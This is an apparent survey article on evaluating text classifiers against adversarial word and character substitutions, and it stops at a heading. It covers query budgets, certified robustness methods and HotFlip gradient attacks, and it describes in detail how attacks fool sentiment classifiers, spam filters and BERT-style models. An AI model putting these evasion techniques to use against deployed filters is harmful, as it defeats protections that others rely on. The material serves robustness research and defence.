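# Worst-case adversarial accuracy of text classifiers under a limited number of queries

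## What worst-case accuracy under a query limit measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers usually judge it by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test texts that it labels correctly. A classifier with high clean accuracy can still fail on texts that differ from the test texts by a word or a letter. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause such a failure. Worst-case adversarial accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly when an adversary picks the most damaging change from an allowed set. The set is usually too large to check in full, so researchers estimate this accuracy with attacks, search programs that try altered texts on the classifier until it mislabels one. Each trial is a query, and many evaluations cap the number of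 queries per text.

The change may be a single word. *TextAttack* (2020), which introduced a software library for running such attacks, gives the example "Perfect performance by the actor", which a sentiment classifier labels positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence. Other attacks alter spelling. For example, a sender might change "claim your free prize" to "claim your fre prize". A reader would still understand the offer, but a spam filter that relies on the word "free" might let the message through.

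### The perturbation set and robust accuracy

An altered photograph can look identical to the original, but two different texts can always be told apart, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out. Researchers therefore have to specify which changes they allow. Some allow changes that keep the text looking similar, such as typos. Others allow changes that keep its meaning, such as synonyms and paraphrases. The perturbation set S(x) contains the text x itself and every altered version of it that the adversary may use.

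Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, build the set word by word. Each word has a short list of permitted substitutes, including the word itself, and S(x) contains every text formed by taking one entry from each list. They make the lists from the original text and forbid replacing the same word twice. An earlier attack recomputed the permitted substitutes after every change, so one replacement could allow or rule out another and the meaning could drift. This also makes it hard to say what the set contains. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the set more generally, using a transformation that generates candidates and constraints that every candidate must satisfy, such as a minimum similarity score.

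These sets are very large. If each of W words has T substitutes, S(x) contains (T + 1)^W texts. Twenty words with eight substitutes each give 9^20, or about 1.2 × 10^19, texts, which would take about 385,000 years to check at a million per second. For IMDB film reviews, Jia and colleagues put the median number of possible perturbations at 10^31 per review.

The choice of perturbation set can matter more than the choice of search. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT, a pretrained language model that they had tuned to classify Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. They used a greedy search, which tries every single-word replacement, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. It succeeded on 39.5% of the texts it attacked when substitutes came from neighbouring word vectors, on 63.2% with the WordNet thesaurus and on 93.2% with HowNet, another lexical database. The model and search method were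 the same each time, though the constraints also differed somewhat between the three sets. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its perturbation set.

With the set fixed, the definition is short. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the test texts, yᵢ the correct label of xᵢ, and f(x) the label that the classifier returns. The indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

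robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over x′ in S(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ].

The minimum is 1 if the classifier labels every member of S(x) correctly and 0 if it mislabels at least one. Because S(x) includes x, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The formula also assumes that the original label is still correct for every member of S(x).

### Accuracy under attack

An attack A with query budget Q, the most queries it may spend on one text, yields a different average:

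accuracy under A at Q = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and A finds no error on xᵢ within Q queries].

Papers also use the names "after-attack accuracy" and "adversarial accuracy" for this figure. It bounds robust accuracy from above. Whenever A finds an error on xᵢ, a failing member of S(xᵢ) exists and the minimum in the first formula is 0 as well. When A finds nothing, a failing member may exist all the same. So each text contributes at least as much to accuracy under attack as to robust accuracy, and the averages stand in the same order. On the other side lies certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which a proof (by interval bounds on the network's internal values, for instance) rules out every error in S(x). For one and the same set,

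certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

Raising the query limit Q cannot raise accuracy under attack if the attack takes the same steps whatever Q is. A run limited to 1,000 queries then starts with the same queries as a run limited to 100, so it finds any error the shorter run finds. If the attack makes random choices, this holds for each individual text only when both runs use the same random seed.

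For some attacks, a run with a higher query limit is not just a continuation of a run with a lower one. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reserves a fixed fraction of Q for finding the words on which a prediction depends, and that ties its limit on changed words to the number of queries left. This attack could therefore change the classifier's prediction on a text at Q = 100 but fail to change it at Q = 300.

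A small example shows how much the query budget can change the measured accuracy. A classifier labels nine of ten test texts correctly. For six of those nine, the perturbation set contains at least one version that the classifier mislabels. An attack finds such a version for five of the six, at queries 5, 40, 90, 600 and 3,000.

| Query budget Q | Errors found | Texts still correct | Accuracy under attack |
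|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 80% |
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 40% |

Robust accuracy is 30%, because the model correctly classifies every version in the set for only three of the ten texts. Accuracy under attack is still 40% after 10,000 queries because one other text has a misclassified version that this attack did not find. With the same model, texts and attack, a report that gave only the row for Q = 10 would put accuracy under attack at 80%, while one that gave only the last row would put it at 40%.

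An average number of queries cannot replace the table, because it does not show how many searches would succeed under a given limit. The five successful searches took 747 queries on average, but a limit of 747 would have stopped one of them.

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, noted that researchers had no established protocol for evaluating the robustness of text classifiers, and that reported accuracy is higher when a test allows the attacker fewer queries. They did not limit queries in their own tests, because that is the hardest condition for a defence.

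### Why a query limit needs a limit on knowledge

Worst-case accuracy at Q needs to be defined over a set of named attacks. If it were defined as the lowest accuracy that any possible attack could reach with Q queries, it would equal robust accuracy from the first query on, and the query limit would have no effect. In the ten-text example, each of the six vulnerable texts has a failing version, and a program could store those six versions in a list. For each vulnerable text, the program would submit the matching version and confirm the error with one query, so accuracy would fall to 30% at Q = 1. Such a program exists for every classifier and every test set, whether or not anybody knows how to write it.

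A query limit constrains only an attacker who lacks some knowledge. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, make this explicit for classifiers of points in space rather than texts. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample or any random choices made during training. If it knew those too, it could reconstruct the classifier and search for errors without any queries. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some adversary, with 99% probability over training samples, causes at least half the error rate that full knowledge would allow.

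Their lower bound on that number rests on a counting argument. Each query in their two-class setting has two possible answers, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q different outcomes, and the adversary has at most 2^q different rules for perturbing inputs to choose from. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a fraction p of the classifiers that training might have produced. The adversary can then succeed against a fraction of at most 2^q × p. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, where κ is the tolerated chance of failure, it needs

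q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p).

With p at one in a million and κ at 1%, the bound is 20 queries. p is small because the attacker doesn't know which classifier training produced. If training could have produced only one classifier, a single rule would work every time, p would be 1 and the bound would vanish.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) restricts the attacker differently. Its definition requires the same adversary to work against every classifier in a class within the stated number of queries, which rules out a program with one model's errors hard-coded.

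Experimenters get a similar effect by fixing the attack program before running it on the model, but the result then applies only to that program. A figure such as "60% at 100 queries" describes a classifier together with either a particular attack or a class of attackers whose knowledge has been specified. The choice of attackers depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, contrasts a spam detector whose adversary cannot access the model with a self-driving car's vision system, where the aim is to measure the worst case, and argues that the two need very different evaluations.

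### What the attacker can see

Most papers describe the attacker's knowledge by level of access. A white-box attack can use the model's parameters and its gradients, which indicate how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's loss. HotFlip, for example, is a white-box attack that uses gradients to search for character changes. A score-based attack uses only the probabilities that the model returns. A label-only attack, also called "hard-label" in the literature, uses only the predicted label.

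Each query gives a score-based attack more information than a label-only attack. Suppose replacing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 70%. A score-based attack keeps the change because the probability fell, whereas a label-only attack gets the same label as before, which provides almost no information. Many label-only attacks therefore replace words at random until the label flips, then restore original words or find closer synonyms while keeping the error.

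More access to the classifier does not guarantee a lower accuracy at a given query budget, because attacks with different levels of access usually differ in other ways too. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews with 50 queries per text. TextFooler, a score-based attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 13.7% of texts. Five label-only attacks, which shared a random starting procedure, succeeded on 90.7%. In successful attacks, TextFooler changed 11% of the words on average, and the label-only attacks changed between 14% and 31%. Because the attacks also differed in search method and amount of change, the comparison cannot show the effect of access alone. Measuring that effect would require both kinds of attack to use the same perturbation set.

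### Edit budgets, query budgets and what counts as a query

The edit budget is the most characters or words that an attack may change in one text, while the query budget limits how long the attack may search. A larger edit budget can lower robust accuracy because it enlarges S(x). Robust accuracy does not depend on the query budget, which affects only how close the accuracy measured under attack can come to it.

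*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sets separate limits on changed words and queries. Attacks can change up to 30% of the words in a news text and 10% in a film review, and can make up to 50 queries per word of the text. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) notes that "perturbation budget" sometimes means the maximum number of replaced words, which is unrelated to queries. In PivotAttack, the limit on changed words depends on how many queries are left.

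A query is one evaluation of the classifier on one text. Gupta and colleagues likewise count forward passes through the model. Several kinds of work are borderline cases under this definition.

Queries used to rank words by importance count toward the limit. Many score-based attacks first delete or mask each word in turn and record how much the score changes, so that they can attack the most influential words first. This uses one query per word before the attack tries any replacements. On a 20-word film review, the ranking uses 20 queries out of a limit of 50. On Yelp reviews, which average 152 words in the test set of Guo and colleagues, an attack limited to 100 queries would usually run out during the ranking.

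Gradient computations need a separate count because they can replace queries. Yoo and colleagues tested an attack on BERT with Yelp reviews, using word vectors to find substitutes. The attack averaged 187 queries when it ranked words by masking them and 55 when it ranked them by gradient, and it succeeded on 33.2% of texts either way. The difference of 132 queries is close to the number of words in a typical Yelp review, as expected if the gradient replaced one masking query per word.

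Only calls to the target classifier usually count toward the query limit. LBA, the label-only attack that Guo and colleagues propose, scores each candidate with a sentence encoder for similarity, a language model for fluency and a grammar checker before deciding whether to query the target. Those calls usually don't count, and neither does training a substitute classifier on the attacker's own machine. A query count therefore measures how often an attack queries the target, and is at best a rough guide to how much computation the attack uses. Guo and colleagues do count the queries used to create the first misclassified text. A comparison that left them out would favour label-only attacks, which depend on that step.

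Whether a query budget applies to each text or to the whole attack also matters. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* describes a setting for the maximum number of model queries, unlimited by default, and a reset before each new text. A budget of 100 on 1,000 test texts therefore permits up to 100,000 queries. That per-text budget is not comparable to Głuch and Urbanke's q, which covers the whole attack. After q queries, their adversary must provide a rule for perturbing every input, with no further access to the classifier. TextAttack also caches earlier results, so a careful report states whether a repeated text counts as a second query.

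### From success rates to accuracy

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an error. To convert it into accuracy under attack one needs the denominator. The TextAttack documentation works through a run on 200 film reviews. The model labelled 157 of them correctly, for a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The library skips texts that the model already gets wrong, so the attack ran on the 157, succeeded on 128 and failed on 29. The success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%. With this denominator,

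accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

The formula for accuracy under attack depends on how success rate is defined. Dividing the 128 successes by all 200 texts gives a success rate of 64%, and accuracy under attack is then clean accuracy minus success rate. Also counting the 43 initial errors as successes raises the rate to 85.5%, and accuracy under attack is then 100% minus success rate.

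Gupta and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the success rate, which equals accuracy under attack only under this last convention. For the 81.5% success rate in the example, their formula gives 18.5%, four points above the actual accuracy under attack. Meng and colleagues describe the success rate in one place as a share of all test examples and in another as a share of the correctly classified ones.

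The discrepancy from using different denominators for the attack success rate is small for a strong classifier but can be most of the result for a weak one. Liang and colleagues report a 93.5% success rate against Qwen2.5, a small language model that they prompted to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics without training it for the task. Its clean accuracy was 23.7%. Its accuracy under attack was 1.5% if the denominator is the correctly classified texts, or 6.5% if it is all texts, with initial errors counted as successes.

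### Several attacks and a finite test set

No single attack finds every error, so evaluators often run several. Li and colleagues report that a BERT news classifier with 94.5% clean accuracy kept 19.1% under TextFooler, 23.5% under TextBugger and 27.2% under BERT-Attack. A common summary is the lowest accuracy, 19.1%. A stricter measure is the share of texts that survive all three attacks, which cannot be calculated from the separate accuracies. Here it could be anywhere from zero to 19.1%. It would be 19.1% if every text that survived TextFooler also survived the other two attacks. It could be zero because the three groups of survivors add up to 69.8% of the test set, less than the 94.5% that the model first labelled correctly, so they need not overlap.

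In the ten-text example, suppose a second attack finds errors on three texts, including the one that the first attack missed. Accuracy is 60% under the second attack alone and 40% under the first, but the two together bring it down to 30%, the true worst case. Counting only the texts that survive every attack gives the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, provided that all the attacks use the same perturbation set. If they do not, the bound applies to the union of their sets. Combining attacks also takes more queries, since three attacks limited to Q queries each may use 3Q on one text.

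Researchers now routinely evaluate image classifiers against a combination of attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses an ensemble of white-box attacks and black-box attacks, which see only the model's outputs. Averaging over attacks is a much milder test than taking the worst case. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) measured 16 defended image models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It found that average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack.

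All these figures also have sampling error, because a test set is only a sample of the texts a classifier might be given. For an accuracy p measured on n texts, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way for 1,000 texts, the sample size Gupta and colleagues use for two of their four datasets, and 4.4 points for the 500 texts Guo and colleagues use. For the 14.5% accuracy on 200 texts in the TextAttack example, it is 4.9 points. A larger sample narrows the margin but doesn't correct for errors the attack failed to find, which always raise the estimate above robust accuracy.

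Testing two classifiers on the same texts allows a more precise comparison than their separate margins of error suggest, because only the texts on which their results differ affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, 40 survive the attack only on the first model and 20 survive it only on the second. The first model's accuracy is 2 points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, even though the margin for each model's accuracy may be 3 points.

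## The view that only a guarantee over every perturbation counts

On this view, accuracy under attack is the wrong figure to rely on, however many queries the attack was allowed. A failed attack on a text shows only that one search found no error within its query limit. A proof that the classifier labels every member of the perturbation set correctly holds for any number of queries, whether the attacker can read the model's parameters or see only its labels.

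Much of the support for this view comes from the record of defences tested only by attacks. Jia and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to train classifiers against a fast spelling attack. The resulting models could still be fooled by a slower search that needed more computation. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an arms race in which developers must keep retraining models as attacks change. A certificate removes the need for this retraining against the perturbations it covers.

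Certification also gives a lower bound on the accuracy at every query budget in the table. In the ten-text example, three texts have no version that the classifier mislabels. If a certifier can prove this for two of them, certified accuracy is 20%, and no attack can reduce accuracy below that at any budget.

### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues' paper is the founding work on certificates for word substitution. Its perturbation sets have as many as 10^271 members for a single IMDB review, too many to check one by one. Jia and colleagues therefore adapt interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. For each number that the network computes, the method calculates a range wide enough to include the value that any text in the set would produce.

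The method first builds a box around the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a neural classifier uses to represent words. For each position in the text, it records the smallest value l and the largest value u of each coordinate across the vectors of the original word and all its substitutes. The resulting box contains all these vectors, along with many points that correspond to no word.

The box then passes through the layers. An affine layer computes weighted sums, Wx + b. A sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the top. Write W⁺ for the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. The new range, in the notation of Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, runs

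from W⁺l + W⁻u + b to W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to the two ends of the range gives the ends of the new range, and [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].

Some networks also multiply two uncertain quantities, and there the extremes must lie among the four products of the end points. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4], those products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the new range is [−4, 8]. Attention layers, which decide how much weight each word gets, add a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1. A word's weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

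largest weight of word c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(l_j)).

A word's weight is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and the other words' scores are at the bottom of theirs, and smallest in the reverse case. For two words with scores in [1, 2] and [0, 1], the weight of the first lies between 0.50 and 0.88.

The last step computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If this bound is above zero, no text in the set can change the prediction, and the method issues a certificate. The method takes only as much compute as a few ordinary passes through the network, because it never lists the combinations of substitutes.

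This method is fast, but its bounds can be too loose. Suppose that a text has one word, that the permitted vectors are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), and that the margin is x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5. The three margins are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so the classifier is right every time and the true minimum is 0.5. But the box allows x₁ to range from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 1 independently. Its lower bound comes from the corner (1, 1), where the margin is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5. No permitted word has that vector, but the method cannot rule it out, so it does not certify the text. A failed proof therefore does not show that the classifier makes an error.

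One remedy, used by Jia and colleagues, is to move the vectors by putting a trainable layer between the standard word vectors and the box. In the example, a layer that replaces x₁ with z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and keeps z₂ = x₂ turns the vectors into (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). The margin is now z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, the box shrinks to a line on which z₁ is always 1, and the lower bound is 0.5, the true minimum. The layer has to come before the box, because otherwise z₁ ranges from 0 to 2 and the bound is −0.5 again. Jia and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development texts either without the extra layer or with the box drawn before it.

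### Training a model so that proofs succeed

For an ordinary classifier the bounds are nearly useless, so Jia and colleagues train the classifier to make them tight. Interval bounds give an upper limit on the loss, the quantity that training reduces, over the whole perturbation set. Their objective mixes this limit with the ordinary loss:

(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper bound on the loss over S(x).

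Here κ sets the weight on robustness. Training starts with boxes shrunk to a point and enlarges them gradually to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 percentage points.

A cruder way to get a guarantee is to give a word and all its substitutes the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that, because substitutes have substitutes of their own, this would give the same vector to 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

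To evaluate their training, they estimated upper and lower limits on robust accuracy using 1,000 IMDB reviews. The upper limit came from a genetic attack, which repeatedly changes and recombines a population of altered texts, in this case 60 texts over 40 iterations per review. The lower limit came from interval bounds. They allowed at most eight substitutes per word and used a language model to exclude those that made the text much less probable. They tested a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short runs of words, an LSTM, which reads the words in sequence, and a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors. For comparison, they used data augmentation, adding four randomly perturbed copies of each training review.

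| Training | Model | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CNN | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | CNN | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | CNN | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Certified training | Bag of words | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Certified training | LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy on these reviews is known to within 0.8 points, or eight reviews, for the CNN with certified training, but it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2% for the CNN with data augmentation. Neither of those bounds is very informative about the model, and narrowing the range would require a better attack or a tighter proof. Certified accuracy is therefore a fair way to compare models only if their developers trained them to be certified, because a low figure for any other model may be due only to loose bounds.

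Results on a second task, natural language inference, show how much an attack alone can miss. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the adversary could change only the second sentence, which was usually short. The best model trained with data augmentation kept 70.8% accuracy under the genetic attack, and the best model with certified training kept 75.0%. But their certified accuracies were 1.4% and 72.7%, respectively. The augmented model may be nearly as robust as the attack suggests, but the attack result cannot establish that.

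For the CNN with certified training, computing certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours. However, each pass through the training data took two to four times as long in certified training as in standard training. The 74.2% figure still has a sampling margin of about 2.7 points either way.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that the classifier returns, whereas interval bounds require access to every layer of the network. It builds a new classifier that makes many randomly altered copies of the text, labels each copy with the original classifier and returns the most frequent label. Two texts that differ in only a few words produce many of the same altered copies, so their label counts cannot differ much.

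For images, the random alteration is usually Gaussian noise added to the pixels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that text has no direct equivalent and treats how to design "noisy prompts" for text-generating models as an open problem. For text classifiers, researchers have settled on masking or deleting words.

The guarantee for masking, in the form that Wang and colleagues build on, follows from counting. Suppose the text has n words and each copy keeps s of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest. The adversary replaces d words. Whenever all the replaced words happen to be masked, the copy is identical to one made from the original text and gets the same label. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most

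Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two labels, the prediction is safe if the winning label's share is above 0.5 + Δ.

Suppose a review has 100 words, each copy keeps 20 of them, and 90% of copies get the correct label. For one, two and three replaced words, Δ is 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49. The winning share exceeds 0.5 + Δ for two words but not for three, so the certified radius, the number of changes that the proof covers, is two. The adversary may replace any two words with any others, synonyms or not. Masking more words makes Δ smaller, which can increase the radius, but it also leaves the classifier fewer words to use, so the winning share tends to fall.

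The guarantee is probabilistic because this example has about 5 × 10^20 possible copies, too many to classify. The evaluator draws a sample and computes a lower confidence limit for the share of all copies that get the correct label. If 3,600 of 4,000 sampled copies get the correct label, the 95% limit is about 89%, which is enough to certify two words. If 90 of 100 do, the limit is about 84%, and the certificate covers only one word. At this confidence level, the procedure may issue a false certificate for up to 5% of texts on average, so the rule that certified accuracy never exceeds robust accuracy holds only up to that error. The error comes from sampling and does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried.

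Smoothing can also cover changes that interval bounds handle badly. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens (words or pieces of words) and certifies predictions within an edit distance counted in tokens, which allows insertions and deletions as well as replacements. Deletion alone is enough because two texts a few edits apart share a long common subsequence, and random deletion often reduces both to the same shorter text. The method deletes a larger fraction of longer texts, which can usually lose more words and still be classified correctly. It raised the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with earlier methods that deleted or masked a fixed fraction, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2%.

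Certification requires many classifier evaluations. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 samples to make each prediction and another 4,000 to certify it. Certifying 1,000 texts at that rate takes five million evaluations, fifty times as many as an attack limited to 100 queries per text could use. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original model without the vote gets no guarantee.

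### How far certificates reach for transformers

The most common objection is that proofs work only for small, older kinds of networks. None of Jia and colleagues' models was a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models. Transformers have many attention layers, each of which multiplies uncertain quantities together, so the bounds used in a proof get looser with each layer.

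Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tightened the bounds in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. A product has more than one valid linear bound. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, for instance, then xy is at most x and at most y, so it is also at most any weighted average of the two. An earlier verifier always used the same bound, whereas their method searches for the best weights. On six-layer transformers, it verified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could.

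The tests are still modest in scale, with models of at most six layers (TinyBERT had four) and perturbations to one word at a time. With six layers and short film reviews, the method averaged 16 minutes per task, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier verifier. Liu and colleagues report the largest radius they could verify around a word's vector, which does not translate directly into certified accuracy. They concede that such a region may contain few real words.

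Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025, *Language Models That Walk the Talk*) address that gap by training the word vectors so that interchangeable words lie close together, then checking whether the verified region covers all of them. They use zonotopes, shapes that record how coordinates vary together. In the earlier example, the three word vectors lie on one line. Unlike a box, a zonotope can follow that line, so it would give the exact minimum of 0.5.

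Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether exchanging gender terms could change a model's prediction of a person's income. They certified 90% of 50 sentences for an eight-layer transformer but only 12% for a ten-layer one, although both models had 88% test accuracy. They say that the larger model may be harder to verify or may be unfair, and the method cannot determine which. For a three-layer detector of toxic comments, they certified 50% of sentences against exchanges of toxic terms. They left out BERT because verifying it was intractable.

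Supporters of certificates can reply that smoothing does not depend on the size of the model. Huang and colleagues certified RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and Wang and colleagues applied a masking method to GPT-3.5 through its public interface. With 1,000 altered copies per text, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews and 3.51 words for news items.

Wang and colleagues' radii count changes to a shortened text, because their method first has a language model cut each text down to its most important words. An attacker who edits the full text might also change which words the model keeps. Their bound multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how stable predictions remain when synonyms fill the masked positions. At γ = 1 the bound is the one derived above. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, but the guarantee then depends on how well that value is justified.

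A certified radius of one or two words also leaves a classifier open to ordinary attacks. When Wang and colleagues applied their defence to Vicuna, an open model, the TextBugger attack still succeeded on 41.3% of film reviews and 29.8% of news items. These results are consistent with the certificates, since an attack may change more words than they cover. A valid guarantee for a large model can therefore be too narrow to show how the model will fare against a real attacker.

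### Lost accuracy and the choice of perturbation set

Certified training makes models less accurate on unaltered texts. The clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN fell from 89% to 81%. The model classified only 86% of even its training reviews correctly, and making the network deeper or wider did not help. The loss was larger in *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), where models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics. Training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy from 72.6% to 63.1% for a CNN and from 74.7% to 54.3% for an LSTM.

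Whether certified training is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews depends on how often attacks occur. On Jia and colleagues' figures, standard training gives 89% accuracy on ordinary reviews and at most 7.9% on attacked ones, while certified training gives 81% and at least 74.2%. If all errors are equally serious, certified training is better once about 11% of incoming reviews are adversarial. A spam filter could easily face that rate of attack, but a program that sorts a company's own archive is very unlikely to.

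Newer training methods aim for robustness with less loss of clean accuracy, but the robust accuracy reported for them is not always certified. Bouri and colleagues penalise a network for having large first and second derivatives, so that small changes in the word vectors cannot move its output far. Their LSTM for film reviews had 88.4% clean accuracy, against 89.1% with standard training. They also report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for the Yahoo CNN, but they define this as accuracy under one attack, measured only on texts that the model had first classified correctly. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the model was right under attack on about 57% of all texts. The derivative bounds could in principle yield real certificates, but the paper reports no certified accuracy for them.

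A proof covers only the perturbation set specified beforehand, and a real adversary may use a word outside that set. This objection applies equally to accuracy under attack, which is also measured over a chosen set, but a certificate at least covers the whole set.

A harder problem is that the proof method limits which sets of perturbations can be certified. Interval bounds need texts of fixed length, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, so they cannot handle insertions or deletions. Replacements are also a problem if any character may become any other at any position, because the bounds then cover every text of that length, and no useful classifier could be certified over all of them. This is why certifiers work with short lists of synonyms. Ways around the restriction include smoothing by deletion and Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own certificates, which limit how fast a network's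 output can change with edit distance.

These wider sets include edits that change a text's meaning, which synonym lists were meant to exclude. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a short review is a single edit, and a classifier with a certified radius of one must give both versions the same label.

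## The view that the attacker should see the model: HotFlip and gradient search

Without a proof, the only evidence about a classifier's worst-case accuracy is its accuracy under attack, which is only as reliable as the attack's search. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) argued in *HotFlip* that the search should use complete knowledge of the model, because this can reveal much larger vulnerabilities than attacks made without it. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) wrote in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* that a white-box attack approximates the worst case, the most damaging change within the allowed set, which black-box heuristics may miss.

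In principle, an attacker who can read the model's parameters is at least as strong as one who can only submit queries, because they can also submit queries and so run all the same attacks. In practice, the extra access lowers the measured accuracy only if a search can use it.

### From a gradient to a character flip

HotFlip attacks classifiers that read text one character at a time. Such a classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every character in the alphabet V. The entry for the character being represented is 1 and the rest are 0. With the four-letter alphabet a, b, c, d, the last letter of "bad" is (0, 0, 0, 1). Changing it to "c" gives (0, 0, 1, 0), so the change is the vector (0, 0, 1, −1). Every replacement, or flip, has this form, with −1 for the old character, +1 for the new one and 0 everywhere else.

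Let J(x, y) be the classifier's loss on text x with correct label y. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so the attacker wants to raise it. For a small step v, calculus gives the approximation J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J · v, the gradient multiplied entry by entry with the step and summed. Only two entries of a flip are nonzero, so only two terms remain:

estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾,

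where i is the position, a the old character and b the new one. Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the derivative is 0.2 for "d", 0.5 for "n" and 1.4 for "P". The estimate is then 0.3 for "moon" and 1.2 for "mooP", and the attack prefers "mooP". In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, this flip moved a news item about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

The derivatives for characters not in the text take almost no extra computation. A network's first layer turns each one-hot vector into a learned character vector, and the derivative for any character is the dot product of its vector and the gradient at that position. One forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient are therefore enough to score every possible flip at every position.

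HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as chains of flips. To insert "x" after the "c" of "cat", the second character changes from "a" to "x", the third from "t" to "a", and the empty fourth position becomes "t". HotFlip adds up the estimates for the three flips. A chain of N flips is a longer vector than a single flip, so HotFlip divides the sum by the vector's length, √(2N). If the three estimates add up to 1.8 and the estimate for a single flip elsewhere is 1.2, the normalised scores are 1.8/√6 = 0.73 for the insertion and 1.2/√2 = 0.85 for the flip, so the flip ranks higher. In their translation experiments, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou found that this normalisation had little effect.

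A gradient describes the loss around one particular text, so the attack has to compute a new one after each change. For three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃, which turn x₀ into x₁ and then x₂, the score is

∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃.

HotFlip uses beam search to build sequences of changes. At each step it keeps the b sequences with the highest scores, computes a gradient for each resulting text, and extends each sequence by one change, up to r changes.

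### What a gradient costs

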